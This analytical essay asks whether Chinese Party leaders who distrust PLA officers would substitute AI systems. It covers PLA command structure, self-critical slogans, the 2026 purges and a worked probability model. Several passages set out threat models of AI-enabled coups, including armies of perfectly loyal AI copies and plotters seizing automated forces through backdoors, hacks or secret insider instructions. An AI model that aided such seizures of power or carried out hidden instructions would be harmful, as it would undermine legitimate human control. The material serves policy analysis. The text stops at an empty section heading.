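# Would the Chinese Communist Party replace distrusted officers with obedient machines?

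## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

The substitution claim is that leaders who distrust their officers will use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions those officers would otherwise make. Applied to China, the claim is that Chinese Communist Party leaders who distrust officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will turn to AI because it would carry out central orders without using judgment of its own. The rival view is that the Party's insistence on absolute control of the army will make its leaders hesitate to hand decisions to machines, much as they hesitate to hand them to people.

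Elsa Kania (2017) raised both ideas in *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study of Chinese military AI. She observed that PLA commanders centralize authority and are reluctant to delegate. That habit could make AI attractive as a way around the army's human and bureaucratic problems, but it could equally make the leadership unwilling to "delegate" to AI and risk losing control. Mark Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, developed the second idea, writing that the operator of an autonomous weapon at some point gives up control to software, which PLA doctrine at the time did not accept. Others have since taken up the first idea, including Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, and a contributor to a Royal Australian Air Force website.

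The Party's habit of centralizing power supports both the forecast that it would replace distrusted officers with machines and the forecast that it would not, so proof of that habit does not settle which is right. Much depends on whether its leaders see a machine as a means of direct control or as another subordinate that might go wrong.

### Who commands the PLA

The PLA is the army of the Party, not the state, and its primary task is still to secure the Party's rule, according to Christian Wirth's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025). The statute uses softer wording. In the English text published by China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the armed forces belong to the people (Article 20) and the Communist Party leads them (Article 21). But talk of "nationalising" the army, so that it would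 serve whichever party won an election, can be considered subversive, according to the South China Morning Post explainer *China's Communist Party and the military*. The explainer also quotes a 2015 article from PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, which blamed the fall of the Soviet regime on the ruling party giving up control of its military.

The Central Military Commission, a Party organ chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. A state commission of the same name has the same members. Holly Snape explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the Party chooses its commission first, and the national legislature votes the same people into the state commission some months later.

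The commission's chairman has final authority over the PLA under the chairman responsibility system, which the Party wrote into its constitution in 2017. The commission's internal rules are not public, but according to a Chinese journal article that Snape cites, they require the chairman to approve troop operations and the appointment or removal of senior officers. Lower Party organizations must ask for instructions and report back on how they carried them out.

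From the regiment upward, according to Yuhan Lim's *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026), each commander serves beside a political commissar of equal standing, and a Party standing committee of five or six people makes all major decisions for the unit. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. The commander carries out the military decisions and the commissar the political ones. The commissar also tells the commander's superior how the commander is doing. In an emergency the commander may decide alone, provided he reports to the committee afterwards.

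Subordinates in the PLA therefore have little discretion, meaning room to decide how, when or whether to carry out an order, even before any machines are introduced. They still exercise it in emergencies, in interpreting ambiguous orders, and in choosing what to tell headquarters. Though minor on paper, these choices matter a great deal in a fast war. PLA doctrine calls for more discretion. It prescribes mission command, in which a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them choose how. Wirth finds that Xi's centralization works against this, because officers at every level push responsibility upward.

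### Incompetent or disloyal

Leaders may doubt an officer's competence, fearing that he will carry out an order badly, or his loyalty, fearing that he will refuse the order, evade it or turn against it. Suppose a brigade commander has orders to take a port by dawn. Better software might prevent him from misreading the situation and sending his troops down the wrong road. But if he has privately concluded that the war is a mistake and falsely reports engine trouble, better advice won't help, because he doesn't want to succeed. The software could also help him make the false report more convincing. Leaders who doubt his loyalty need a machine that acts without him, or at least one that lets headquarters see what he is really doing.

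Chinese officials do not separate loyalty from competence. In January 2026 the authorities removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. The official explanations listed in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) include undermining the chairman responsibility system and endangering the Party's absolute control, which are charges of disloyalty. They also include damaging the PLA's ability to fight, which sounds more like a complaint about competence. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, K. Tristan Tang notices a similar mixture in PLA Daily articles on "battlefield execution", the ability of front-line commanders to carry out their superiors' intent. Tang thinks the articles suggest that senior officers are worried about how to balance commanders' autonomy with political control.

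Some cases are borderline. Joel Wuthnow writes in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* that officers may feign compliance while pursuing their own interests, and that because trust between Xi and the army is low, he cannot be fully confident in what it tells him about its own readiness. An officer who pads a readiness report might be loyal, frightened and bad at his job all at once. The distinction still matters, because evidence that leaders think their officers are inexperienced shows at most that they want help, not that they want to replace the officers.

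### Which machine, and whose job

PLA writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and fighting. The term covers very different machines. A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes or ranks options for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The PLA's official dictionary has a similar entry for an "artificial intelligence weapon", which, in Kania's translation, uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Chinese theorists have also adopted the distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and keeps ultimate authority without approving every shot.

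A machine might replace any of three people. One is the soldier who fires, who has almost no authority but much practical power, because he can refuse to shoot. An autonomous weapon removes that possibility, which makes it the natural purchase for a leader who doubts his troops' loyalty.

A staff officer who plans, by contrast, rarely gets the chance to defy anyone, because he gathers reports, works out routes and supplies, and drafts options for someone else to choose from. Software that does his work would mostly address doubts about competence, and it may do so badly. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), an article about headquarters staffs working with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own), calls for a dramatic change in officers' education so that they learn how the agents work and even how to build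 them. Kania had raised the same difficulty about the PLA, where AI-enabled systems may in many cases need more skilled personnel. Software might therefore not relieve a shortage of capable officers, since the party could need such officers to run it.

The Party most closely guards the commander's authority to decide. The South China Morning Post, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reported on a program with supreme command authority, though only inside computer war games. A real commander can lose much of his role without anyone abolishing it. If he has four minutes to choose from a ranked list, and must justify himself to the Party committee whenever he passes over the top option, he will usually take that option, even though he formally still makes the decision.

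### Where the discretion goes

The substitution claim could hold even if the Party would never let machines take charge, because the discretion that officers lose can pass to the top leadership. Suppose headquarters in Beijing fixes the targets, the timing and the conditions for calling off an attack, and a fleet of drones follows those instructions. No colonel decides anything, and the leaders control more than they did before, because nobody below them can soften or delay the order.

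*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) makes a mild version of this point, noting that decision-support systems can be used to centralize command and coordinate many weapons at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) describes the extreme version, in which military and government leaders could replace human personnel altogether with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters to seize power. A Chinese statement that humans must make the decisions therefore does not refute the substitution claim, because those humans could be Party leaders rather than officers.

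The reply regains some force in cases that a machine's orders do not cover. An order to hold the harbour, for example, does not settle what to do about a hospital ship. Headquarters can try to decide such cases in advance, but it cannot foresee them all. It can decide on the day if its communications survive. Otherwise the machine decides, and it then has the discretion that the leaders wanted to abolish. The engineers who set its thresholds also gain some discretion, so a suspicious Party has to trust them too. PLA specialists are aware of the problem. Metcalf summarizes a 2019 article by researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and reads every ethical concern they list as implying that intelligent systems might act independently or in ways nobody anticipated.

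### The four links

For the claim to be true of the PLA, four things have to hold, each building on the ones before it:

1. Party leaders doubt their officers. Speeches, regulations and dismissals can show this, and can sometimes show which doubt it is.
2. They believe that machines carry out orders more dependably than those officers do. A leader may despair of his generals and think even less of software.
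3. They give machines work that officers did. A contract for software does not establish this, since the software may only let the same officers do more.
4. They do so because of the doubt.

The claim is less likely than it sounds when told as a story, because all four steps must hold. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 24 per cent.

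Motive is the hardest part to establish, because leaders who fully trusted their officers would still have good reasons to buy military AI. Kania listed several in 2017: more sensor data than commanders could process, fighting that might move faster than human thought, and close study of what the Americans were doing. Probasco and colleagues point out that the United States, Israel and Ukraine also have decision-support systems, and distrust of officers is not the usual explanation for those. If distrust is a motive in China, machines should appear first where leaders trust officers least, and officers should have fewer ways to override them. If speed is the reason, machines should appear where seconds count, as in air defence, regardless of who is in charge. Motives can also be mixed. The weaker claim that distrust only adds to a demand that would exist anyway is easier to believe but much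 harder to test.

### How much weight Chinese sources bear

PLA Daily is the best source for what the PLA officially endorses. As Jaehwan Lim stresses, nothing appears in it without authorization, so a view it prints year after year is an official position, whatever individual officers believe. The paper does occasionally publish disagreements. Metcalf cites a 2021 column in which two writers took nearly opposite views on whether unmanned systems would eventually do almost all the fighting.

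Military journals come next and offer more technical detail, but their contributors write indirectly. According to Metcalf, a PLA researcher worried about accountability for autonomous weapons will summarize Western scholars who share the worry, because only the Party may recommend policy. Such a summary may hint at the researcher's own view or only report what the scholars think.

Procurement notices carry little authority as doctrine, but they are good evidence of conduct because the units that issue them want bids from companies and have no reader to persuade. Still, a notice proves only that some unit wanted a thing, not that it arrived or worked. Probasco and colleagues had only public notices to work from. Many were for sums small enough to suggest experiments, and the notices are no longer online for others to check. Engineering papers rank lowest for this purpose. They can show that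 a team built something and ran it in a laboratory, but they reveal very little about whether any general wants it, and the team has an interest in making it sound important.

The Party is unlikely to state the motive openly in any of these sources. It does criticize its officers in print, so there is published evidence of its doubts about them. But a writer who explained in PLA Daily that the leadership was buying machines because it could not trust the officers reading the article would insult those readers and pass judgment on generals whom Xi himself had promoted. Jaehwan Lim makes a similar point about the purges, that no one can argue in the commission's own newspaper that the chairman's campaign encourages officers to lie. Outsiders have to read between the lines, which Arran Hope (2026) calls "an inexact science" in *State Media Signaled Purges Prior to Zhang Youxia's Demise*. One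 would expect silence about distrust as a motive whether the substitution claim were true or false, so that silence is hardly evidence either way.

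## The general argument that autocrats will want robot forces

Early versions of the argument were about soldiers facing a crowd, not officers at a headquarters. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *The Case against Killer Robots* in 2012 to press for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to shoot their own people, while robots would have to follow the order, however inhumane. A year later Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, warned the UN Human Rights Council that states might use such weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorize their populations. He also repeated a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

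Heather Roff analyzed the ruler's incentives in a March 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She drew on a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how leaders survive in office. In that theory, a ruler needs the support of a "winning coalition" and keeps its members loyal with money, jobs and status. Roff argued that he could stop providing these rewards if he had a cheap and reliable way to oppress the members instead. She imagined autonomous weapons connected to systems that recognize faces and track people's movements and social media. Members of the coalition might then support the ruler out of fear. She expected the weapons to spread between countries as drones had, through open sales or a black market, so the ruler wouldn't need to invent them himself.

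Roff answered two objections. The first was that rulers need bureaucracies, and the people in them want something in return for their support. She accepted this, but replied that every earlier system of terror had depended on fickle and corruptible humans, so history may be a poor guide to one that does not. The second was that people would eventually rise up against constant surveillance and violence. She thought this would depend on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology.

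Her answer about bureaucracies applies much better to the people who do the shooting than to those who collect taxes or repair the robots. A reader's comment under the Duck of Minerva post makes the more modest and believable claim that riot-control robots could shrink the loyal force a ruler needs, but not eliminate it, even if they still required human supervision. The unarmed operators would be fewer than the police they replaced and would work in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could guard many of them. Digital records would show what each operator did.

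The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in July 2016 that a discussion of AI weapons confined to wealthy democracies could miss important trends. His essay, *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?*, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and is listed by his think tank, CNAS. In a 2018 article for the Texas National Security Review, he wrote that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so handing some military decisions to algorithms and relying less on humans to fight is "inherently attractive" to them. This argument is closer to the substitution claim than Roff's, because it concerns decisions in war as well as the willingness to shoot.

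But Horowitz also thought that nearly every kind of government had reasons to want military AI. Democracies can use it to keep soldiers out of danger, and rich countries with small populations can use it to make up for a shortage of recruits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about what could happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. They write that even dictators rely on supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader they dislike. AI that follows the dictator's commands could end that dependence. Their argument covers automated bureaucracies as well as armies, so it addresses the objection that Roff only half answered. They also think the arrangement could last, because a regime could store a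 copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, whereas it can never be sure that human supporters will stay loyal.

All this requires machines that can do work such as running a ministry, so they would have to be far more capable than the ones in Roff's argument. That argument required only weapons that can pick a face out of a crowd, which is enough to frighten people.

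### Refusal, defection and coups

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, distinguishes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organizations. They can also overthrow the government, or stand aside while somebody else does.

Both happened in Madagascar within a few days in October 2025. Protests over power cuts, water shortages and police brutality had begun on 25 September. On Saturday 11 October, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit left their barracks, urged the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot" and joined the protesters, according to the German broadcaster DW. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. By the following Tuesday, a colonel had announced on national radio or television that the army had taken power, as Taha (2025) reported in *Madagascar protests*.

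A machine would change each stage differently. At the first stage, a soldier may refuse because the people he is supposed to shoot remind him of his own children, or because he decides that the order is illegal. With an autonomous weapon, only the people who launch it can refuse, and there may be very few of them, far from the crowd. Better surveillance could also prevent the confrontation. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government.

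Defection is worse for a ruler than refusal, because he loses a unit and his opponents gain one. The risk of defection also limits what he can do long before any shooting starts, since he can't do too much harm to the part of the population his soldiers come from. Robots have no relatives in that population. But if he replaced only the riot police with robots, the rest of the army could still defect. If CAPSAT had marched out of its barracks to face police robots, the robots would have had to fight trained soldiers. A ruler is fully protected against defection only when his machines can defeat whatever human units he has kept.

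In a coup, officers use the forces they command to take power for themselves or for someone they prefer. A machine that only follows orders has no such ambitions, so it will not start a coup. But it will carry one out if ordered to by a plotter it recognizes as its commander.

Madagascar is good evidence that soldiers can bring down a president quickly, but it offers no evidence that presidents respond by buying robots. The country also struggles to supply electricity and water, so it would have trouble keeping a robot army running.

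### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a ruler must choose between an officer and a machine for a mission. In this example, with invented numbers, the officer handles the situation well with probability 0.7 and obeys the order with probability 0.9. If the two are independent, the mission succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The machine is less capable but more obedient. It handles the situation well with probability 0.6 and does what the order specifies with probability 0.99, so the mission succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594.

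The ruler should choose the officer, even though the officer is ten times as likely as the machine to disobey. He should switch to the machine only if he thinks the officer's chance of obeying is below about 0.85 (0.594 ÷ 0.7).

Competence doubt alone can move that threshold. The less capable the ruler thinks the officer is, the more loyal the officer has to be to keep the job:

| Chance that the officer handles the situation well | Compliance below which the ruler prefers the machine |
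|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Below 0.594 | The machine wins even against a perfectly loyal officer |

If an officer's compliance stays at 0.9, the ruler replaces him once his competence drops below 0.66. The ruler then thinks the officer is less able, but no less loyal than before. The ruler might also switch because the machine has improved, even if his opinion of the officer hasn't changed. If the machine's chance of handling the situation well rises from 0.6 to 0.64, it narrowly beats the original officer. So we can't tell from the purchase alone whether a ruler who replaces officers with machines doubts their loyalty, doubts their competence, or has been offered better software.

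The machine's 0.99 is the most questionable of these numbers, because it depends on an AI system reliably doing what its owner orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that there is no agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI.

So far disobedience has meant only a failed mission, but sometimes it leads to a coup. Suppose a successful mission is worth 1 to the ruler, a failed one 0 and a coup −20, and one act of disobedience in ten grows into a coup. An officer who disobeys a tenth of the time then brings a 1 per cent risk of a coup on each mission, and his value falls from 0.63 to 0.43. If the machine's failures never lead to a coup, its value stays at 0.594, well above the officer's. The officer would now need compliance of about 0.96, instead of 0.85, to match the machine.

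The possibility of a coup also changes which fault matters more. If a coup is impossible, losing a percentage point of competence hurts the ruler slightly more than losing a percentage point of compliance (0.009 against 0.007). Once a coup is possible, the loss from a point of compliance rises to 0.027, three times the loss from a point of competence. A ruler could then reasonably accept a machine that he knows is worse at the job. He is better off with the machine if he thinks a coup is more than 3.6 times as bad as a successful mission is good, so he doesn't have to value his office at anything like 20 missions.

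### Who controls the machines

That calculation assumed nobody could turn the machines against their owner, but whoever programs, maintains or hacks them may gain the power the officers lost. Heyns had already told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that autonomous weapons were vulnerable to hacking and that criminals or other private groups could capture them and use them against the state.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection to their own argument, warning that automated armies could make coups more likely. A plotter might use political subversion, a cyberattack, a backdoor (a hidden way into the software) or secret instructions from an insider. He might work for a foreign enemy or the company that built the army, or he might already hold office and use the machines to seize more power than the law allows. They add that a cyberattack on such an army is especially tempting because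 it can give the attacker control of the weapons as well as deny them to their owner.

In the invented example, the ruler should go back to his officers if the chance that an outsider takes over the machines and removes him is greater than about 0.8 per cent per mission. The more he fears losing power, the less the quality of the mission matters to him, until his choice depends only on whether a coup is more likely to come from his officers, at 1 per cent, or from the people who control the machines.

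It is far from obvious whether a ruler would be safer depending on a few engineers than on an army. A reader who commented on Duck of Minerva rightly pointed out that a small group is easier to supervise than a large one. A ruler can pay a few hundred engineers very well and keep their families under watch, which he could never do for an entire army. But each engineer could do much more damage than an ordinary colonel. A colonel who wants to seize the palace has to persuade his captains, who have to persuade their soldiers, and any of them might refuse or inform on him. Someone with the password to a fleet of drones may not have to persuade anybody. Soldiers' freedom to refuse orders makes them unreliable for repression, but it also protects the ruler from other people who want to command them.

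A ruler could divide control of the machines, for instance by requiring two agencies to approve every order, so that no single engineer could take them over. But either agency could then stop the machines in a crisis by withholding its approval, and the ruler would again depend on people who can refuse. If he keeps sole control to avoid this, a plotter has to steal or copy only one set of credentials. Good engineering might reduce both dangers, but it is hard to see how he could eliminate both.

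For this reason, the argument is better support for the claim that autocrats will want robot forces than for the claim that such forces will keep them safe. Autocrats may also want robot forces less once they understand the risk. A ruler can see for himself that a regiment is marching in the wrong direction, but he probably can't find a backdoor in a million lines of code and would have to ask an engineer whether there was one.

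### From crowds to foreign armies

Only some of this reasoning applies to a war abroad, because much of it concerns repression at home. Soldiers who would refuse to shoot their neighbours may be willing to shoot a foreign enemy who is shooting at them. The fear that troops will side with the people they are sent to fight is therefore much weaker in an ordinary war, though it could return if the enemy spoke the same language or the soldiers thought the war unjust.

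Other human failings matter more in war. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, Salinas (2024) describes them from experience leading American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers freeze, tire and hesitate. Attacks stall and defenders surrender long before they have lost the physical means to continue. Autonomous weapons would drive past the burning wrecks of other machines and keep going until they were programmed to stop, so a battle might follow its plan more closely than battles usually do.

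A ruler who thinks his plan is good and his troops are timid would welcome machines that press on where soldiers would stop. If the plan is bad, though, those machines may turn a mistake into a disaster. Soldiers who halt in front of an unexpected minefield have failed to carry out their orders, but they have also alerted headquarters to the minefield.

War also requires more competence. Protesters don't usually jam radio signals, set up decoys or shoot down drones, but a foreign army will try to do all three. The example's figure of 0.6 for the machine might be reasonable for clearing a square but far too high for landing on a defended beach. The machine's greater obedience would then matter less, because it could obey an order to attack and still hit the wrong ship.

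The fear of a coup applies almost equally to forces built for foreign wars, because an army strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy is usually strong enough to overthrow its own government, whether or not its officers would fire on crowds. A ruler might therefore want to automate forces that he never intends to use at home. For a party army like the PLA, however, fighting foreign enemies and protecting the regime at home are hard to separate.

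An autocrat who wanted robot forces would still need his officers' help to build them. Horowitz expected the greatest resistance where AI threatened the jobs that bring status and promotion. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been slow to invest in drones, and the American military had failed to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. An autocrat can overrule objections more easily than an American defence secretary. But the officers who stand to lose their authority would probably also test the machines and tell him whether they work.

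## The "Five Incapables" and the purges: what the Party says against its officers

The substitution claim depends first on Party leaders doubting their officers. The best-known evidence is the "Five Incapables", a 2015 slogan listing what some PLA commanders cannot do: judge the situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops and deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, told a US congressional commission that these are the fundamentals of combat leadership at every level of command (*PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, 2019).

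The Chinese sentence behind the "Five Incapables", which PLA Daily printed in October 2015 and Blasko quotes in a footnote, is a complaint that some commanders can't do these five things once they leave their *jiguan*, the staff and offices of their headquarters. The usual English version leaves out that condition. Software that did staff work might help such a commander, but he would still be in command. None of the five failings is a refusal to obey. Failing to understand what superiors intend comes closest, because it is hard to tell from Beijing whether an officer has misread an order or is pretending to.

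PLA writers do not say how many commanders "some" refers to, or what rank they hold. Blasko takes the constant repetition of the criticism as a sign that the problem is widespread. It extends to senior officers, since in 2018 the army gave the commanders and staff of its five theatre armies and 13 group armies six and a half days of training on it.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard professor, counted the PLA Daily articles that used this slogan and four related ones through 2018, and Blasko published the totals. The yearly averages below start from the year each slogan appeared or, for the Two Inabilities, came back into use.

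| Slogan | From | Subject of the doubt | Articles | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Incompatibles | 2006 | Whether the PLA is modern enough to win wars and able to carry out its missions | 120 | 9 |
| Two Inabilities | 2013 | Whether the PLA can fight a modern war and its officers can command one | 169 | 28 |
| Two Big Gaps | 2013 | How far the PLA lags behind China's security needs and the leading foreign armies | 78 | 13 |
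| Three Whethers | 2014 | Whether the PLA will always accept the Party's absolute leadership, can win, and has competent commanders | 27 | 5 |
| Five Incapables | 2015 | Whether some commanders can do the basic work of command | 163 | 41 |

The figures add up to 557, but the number of separate articles is smaller because one article may use several slogans. Only the Three Whethers concerns loyalty, and PLA Daily used it less than a seventh as often per year as the Five Incapables. But its use grew every year, which Blasko thought might mean senior leaders were becoming more worried about loyalty.

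The slogans have since become rarer. Blasko and Gunnell (2025) found the Five Incapables several times in 2023 but last saw the Three Whethers, the only slogan about loyalty, in 2022. They think Chinese counterintelligence probably noticed that foreigners were reading the slogans. If so, the decline doesn't show that confidence has recovered. Counting slogans is also a poor way to measure doubts about loyalty, because a new wave of purges began in the summer of 2023, shortly after they stopped seeing the Three Whethers.

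### What the PLA prescribes

PLA texts prescribe exercises, courses and better schools for the failings these slogans describe. The army said its 17 large exercises in 2016, which moved units between regions, were meant to cure the Five Incapables. In the summer of 2018 all four services trained senior officers on the problem. The navy's guidance was to train officers before crews, and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, brought together more than 200 generals and mid-ranking officers. Units also began teaching the "Five Abilities", the same list rewritten as skills. Blasko and Gunnell report that Xi and others have since called for further reform of the military academies to overcome the Five Incapables.

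None of these remedies involves AI. That is unsurprising for those from 2016 and 2018, when little military AI was ready for use, but the calls for academy reform date from 2022 and 2023. All the remedies are meant to improve the officers, which would be wasted effort if the leadership expected to do without them.

Military leaders doubted their officers' competence, but some of their responses would slowly give officers more discretion. In January 2019 the Central Military Commission issued an opinion that honest mistakes made while taking the initiative should not count against an officer's promotion. The navy was debating whether to stop sending senior "instructor captains" to sea to guide ships' captains, an arrangement that critics compared to babysitting. A flotilla commander said that captains must be allowed to command independently, but that the change should be made prudently.

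PLA Daily also criticized commanders who were afraid, unwilling or unable to use the "new-type combat forces" assigned to them. In 2018, a battalion commander whose unit had the newest Type 99A tanks lost an exercise and explained that his unit had studied only what older tanks could do. An officer like him might well struggle with an AI system too. A leader could instead conclude that a machine should replace the officer, but that conclusion appears in none of the PLA texts that Blasko quotes on these failures.

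### Self-criticism as routine

One objection is that the PLA criticizes itself whatever its leaders privately think. It has long done so. *The Pentagon-PLA Disconnect* (Blasko, 2008), written years before Xi took over the army, noted that a PLA book on strategy places knowing oneself ahead of knowing the enemy. The Two Inabilities goes back to Deng Xiaoping. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) describes the practice as the army's way of praising units for progress while urging them to work harder. It continues in 2026. Takshashila Institution's *The PLA's Burden of Finished Tasks* (2026) describes a PLA Daily commentary urging readers to use their fixation on unsolved problems for review and improvement.

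The habit can also produce criticism on demand. Once units learned that their superiors wanted them to discover problems, some began to find the same ones repeatedly to show off. By early 2015, PLA Daily was calling this the "problem show". Some of the articles in Johnston's count may therefore reflect what editors and political officers thought they were supposed to print.

But a routine criticism can still be sincere. The US Defense Department's 2023 report on China, as the Taipei Times (2023) summarized it, said that the PLA's self-assessments "represent genuine anxieties" among the leadership and would probably speed up modernization. Blasko also rejects the idea that they are meant to deceive, because they are written for a Chinese audience and the official white papers for foreigners omit them. The change under Xi is more informative than the habit itself. The main slogan of his predecessor,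 Hu Jintao, was about the army's modernization and its ability to carry out its missions, whereas several of Xi's single out the officers. The counts are good evidence that the doubt exists, but they don't measure how strong it is.

### The generals who fell

The evidence that the Party doubts its officers' loyalty comes mainly from the purges. China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission on 28 August 2026, seven months after their fall, which left two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In September the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, decided to expel both men from the Party, and their cases went to military prosecutors. The Party's Central Committee confirmed the purges at its meeting in late October.

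The commission has stayed almost empty. That October meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the armed forces and is the commission's only member besides Xi, to the Politburo (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two filled seats in early November, after the Party expelled 33 people on 29 October. Xi may be leaving the other five seats empty because he trusts nobody enough to fill them. He may also be waiting for the Party congress in the second half of 2027, or lack the time to vet candidates, since Wuthnow reports that he has helped choose officers down to the commanders of group armies.

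These purges reached further into the operational command than the earlier ones. Wuthnow wrote in early 2025 that Xi rarely dismissed operational commanders, perhaps because he needed their expertise or because they had fewer chances to take bribes. But Liu ran the department that carries out the commission's orders for military operations. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, describes Liu and Zhang Youxia as seasoned professionals with combat experience, and notes that neither of the commission's two remaining members is a professionally trained military officer.

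Zhang Youxia warned in 2009 that the PLA's lack of recent combat was widening the gap with foreign armies. If competence had been Xi's main worry, he would have had good reason to keep Zhang.

### Corruption, disloyalty and incompetence

The official charges are more mixed than this suggests. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two men had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. The charges also included dereliction of duty, which is close to incompetence, although a very able officer can also neglect his duty.

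A general who sells command of a brigade is corrupt, but he might obey every order he receives in a war. The buyer may be incompetent, because he got the job with money instead of merit, and he may be loyal to the general who sold it to him instead of Xi. So one sale can give the leadership grounds to complain of corruption, incompetence and disloyalty, though about different people. This doesn't mean that every corrupt officer is disloyal, or that corruption is the real reason the Party removed every officer it calls corrupt. Outsiders cannot see the evidence in these cases, and a bribery charge is a convenient way to remove a rival.

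Corruption also gives a ruler a reason to distrust machines. Many of the officers purged since 2023 had worked in the Rocket Force or the Equipment Development Department, the PLA's procurement arm. Wuthnow thinks the purges there suggest that the PLA may have received substandard equipment, though nobody has confirmed this. Autonomous weapons would have to pass through the same kind of office, and the officials who approve them might take bribes.

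The bribery cases from 2023 are weak evidence about who would obey in a crisis, so accounts that treat the whole campaign as a hunt for disloyal officers claim too much. The cases of Zhang Youxia and Liu are much better evidence, because the Party has accused them of disloyalty since January. Yang thinks the affair plausibly damaged Xi's confidence in professional commanders generally. But even these charges concern power and factions at the top, and the Party has not accused either man of refusing to carry out an operation.

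### False reports

Lying to headquarters is a milder kind of disloyalty. Military disciplinary rules from late 2025 prohibit false war-preparedness and fabricated training results. Blasko and Gunnell cite a 2022 PLA Daily article that had already complained of shortcuts, lowered standards and falsified scores in training. Most armies forbid false reports, but after that earlier complaint, the new rules are official evidence that the leadership believes the problem is real and continuing.

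They are also the best evidence of doubt about the honesty of ordinary officers, as distinct from the intrigues of a few generals. Around the same time, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, noted a series of at least 26 articles in PLA Daily, one of which called the army's struggle against corruption "severe and complex".

An officer who invents a gunnery score may still fight well, but his superiors lack accurate information about his unit. Sensors that recorded every shot and sent the results straight to headquarters would provide it without taking any decisions away from him. The purges may make reporting less accurate. Yang expects frightened officers to send up distorted information, and Jaehwan Lim argues that this spoils the data on which military AI depends.

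### Officers replaced by officers

So far Xi has replaced distrusted officers with other officers. In July 2026 the PLA named two new generals, according to ABC News' *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that by August newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. In November observers identified the new theatre commanders from the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

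Yang expected in February that Xi would choose loyalty over competence in refilling the top posts, and would watch more closely any experts he had to appoint. Xi can do both without AI, but both could fail. Many of the officers who fell from 2023 onward were his own appointees, so he has reason to doubt their successors too, and having to replace officers repeatedly might make him more interested in machines. But Yang also expects the purges to teach officers blind obedience. If that happens, Xi's officers will behave rather like obedient machines and be no better at judging a battle, although he will find it hard to tell which of them are loyal and which are only afraid.

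The Party almost certainly doubts its officers' competence. The PLA has published these doubts for years, in its own newspaper and under Xi's authority, and has organized exercises around them. Doubt about loyalty is well established for the most senior officers, some of whom the Party has accused by name. It is much less well established for the colonels and majors who would make most of the decisions in a battle, where the evidence is a slogan last seen in 2022 and rules against false reports.

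The two doubts therefore mostly concern different officers. Software might partly take over the work of the commanders whose battlefield judgment the PLA criticizes. The generals accused of disloyalty held posts in which they built factions, handed out promotions and advised Xi, and an AI system that made brigade commanders' decisions for them would have done little to stop those generals.

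## Command that skips levels and the first applications of the claim to the PLA

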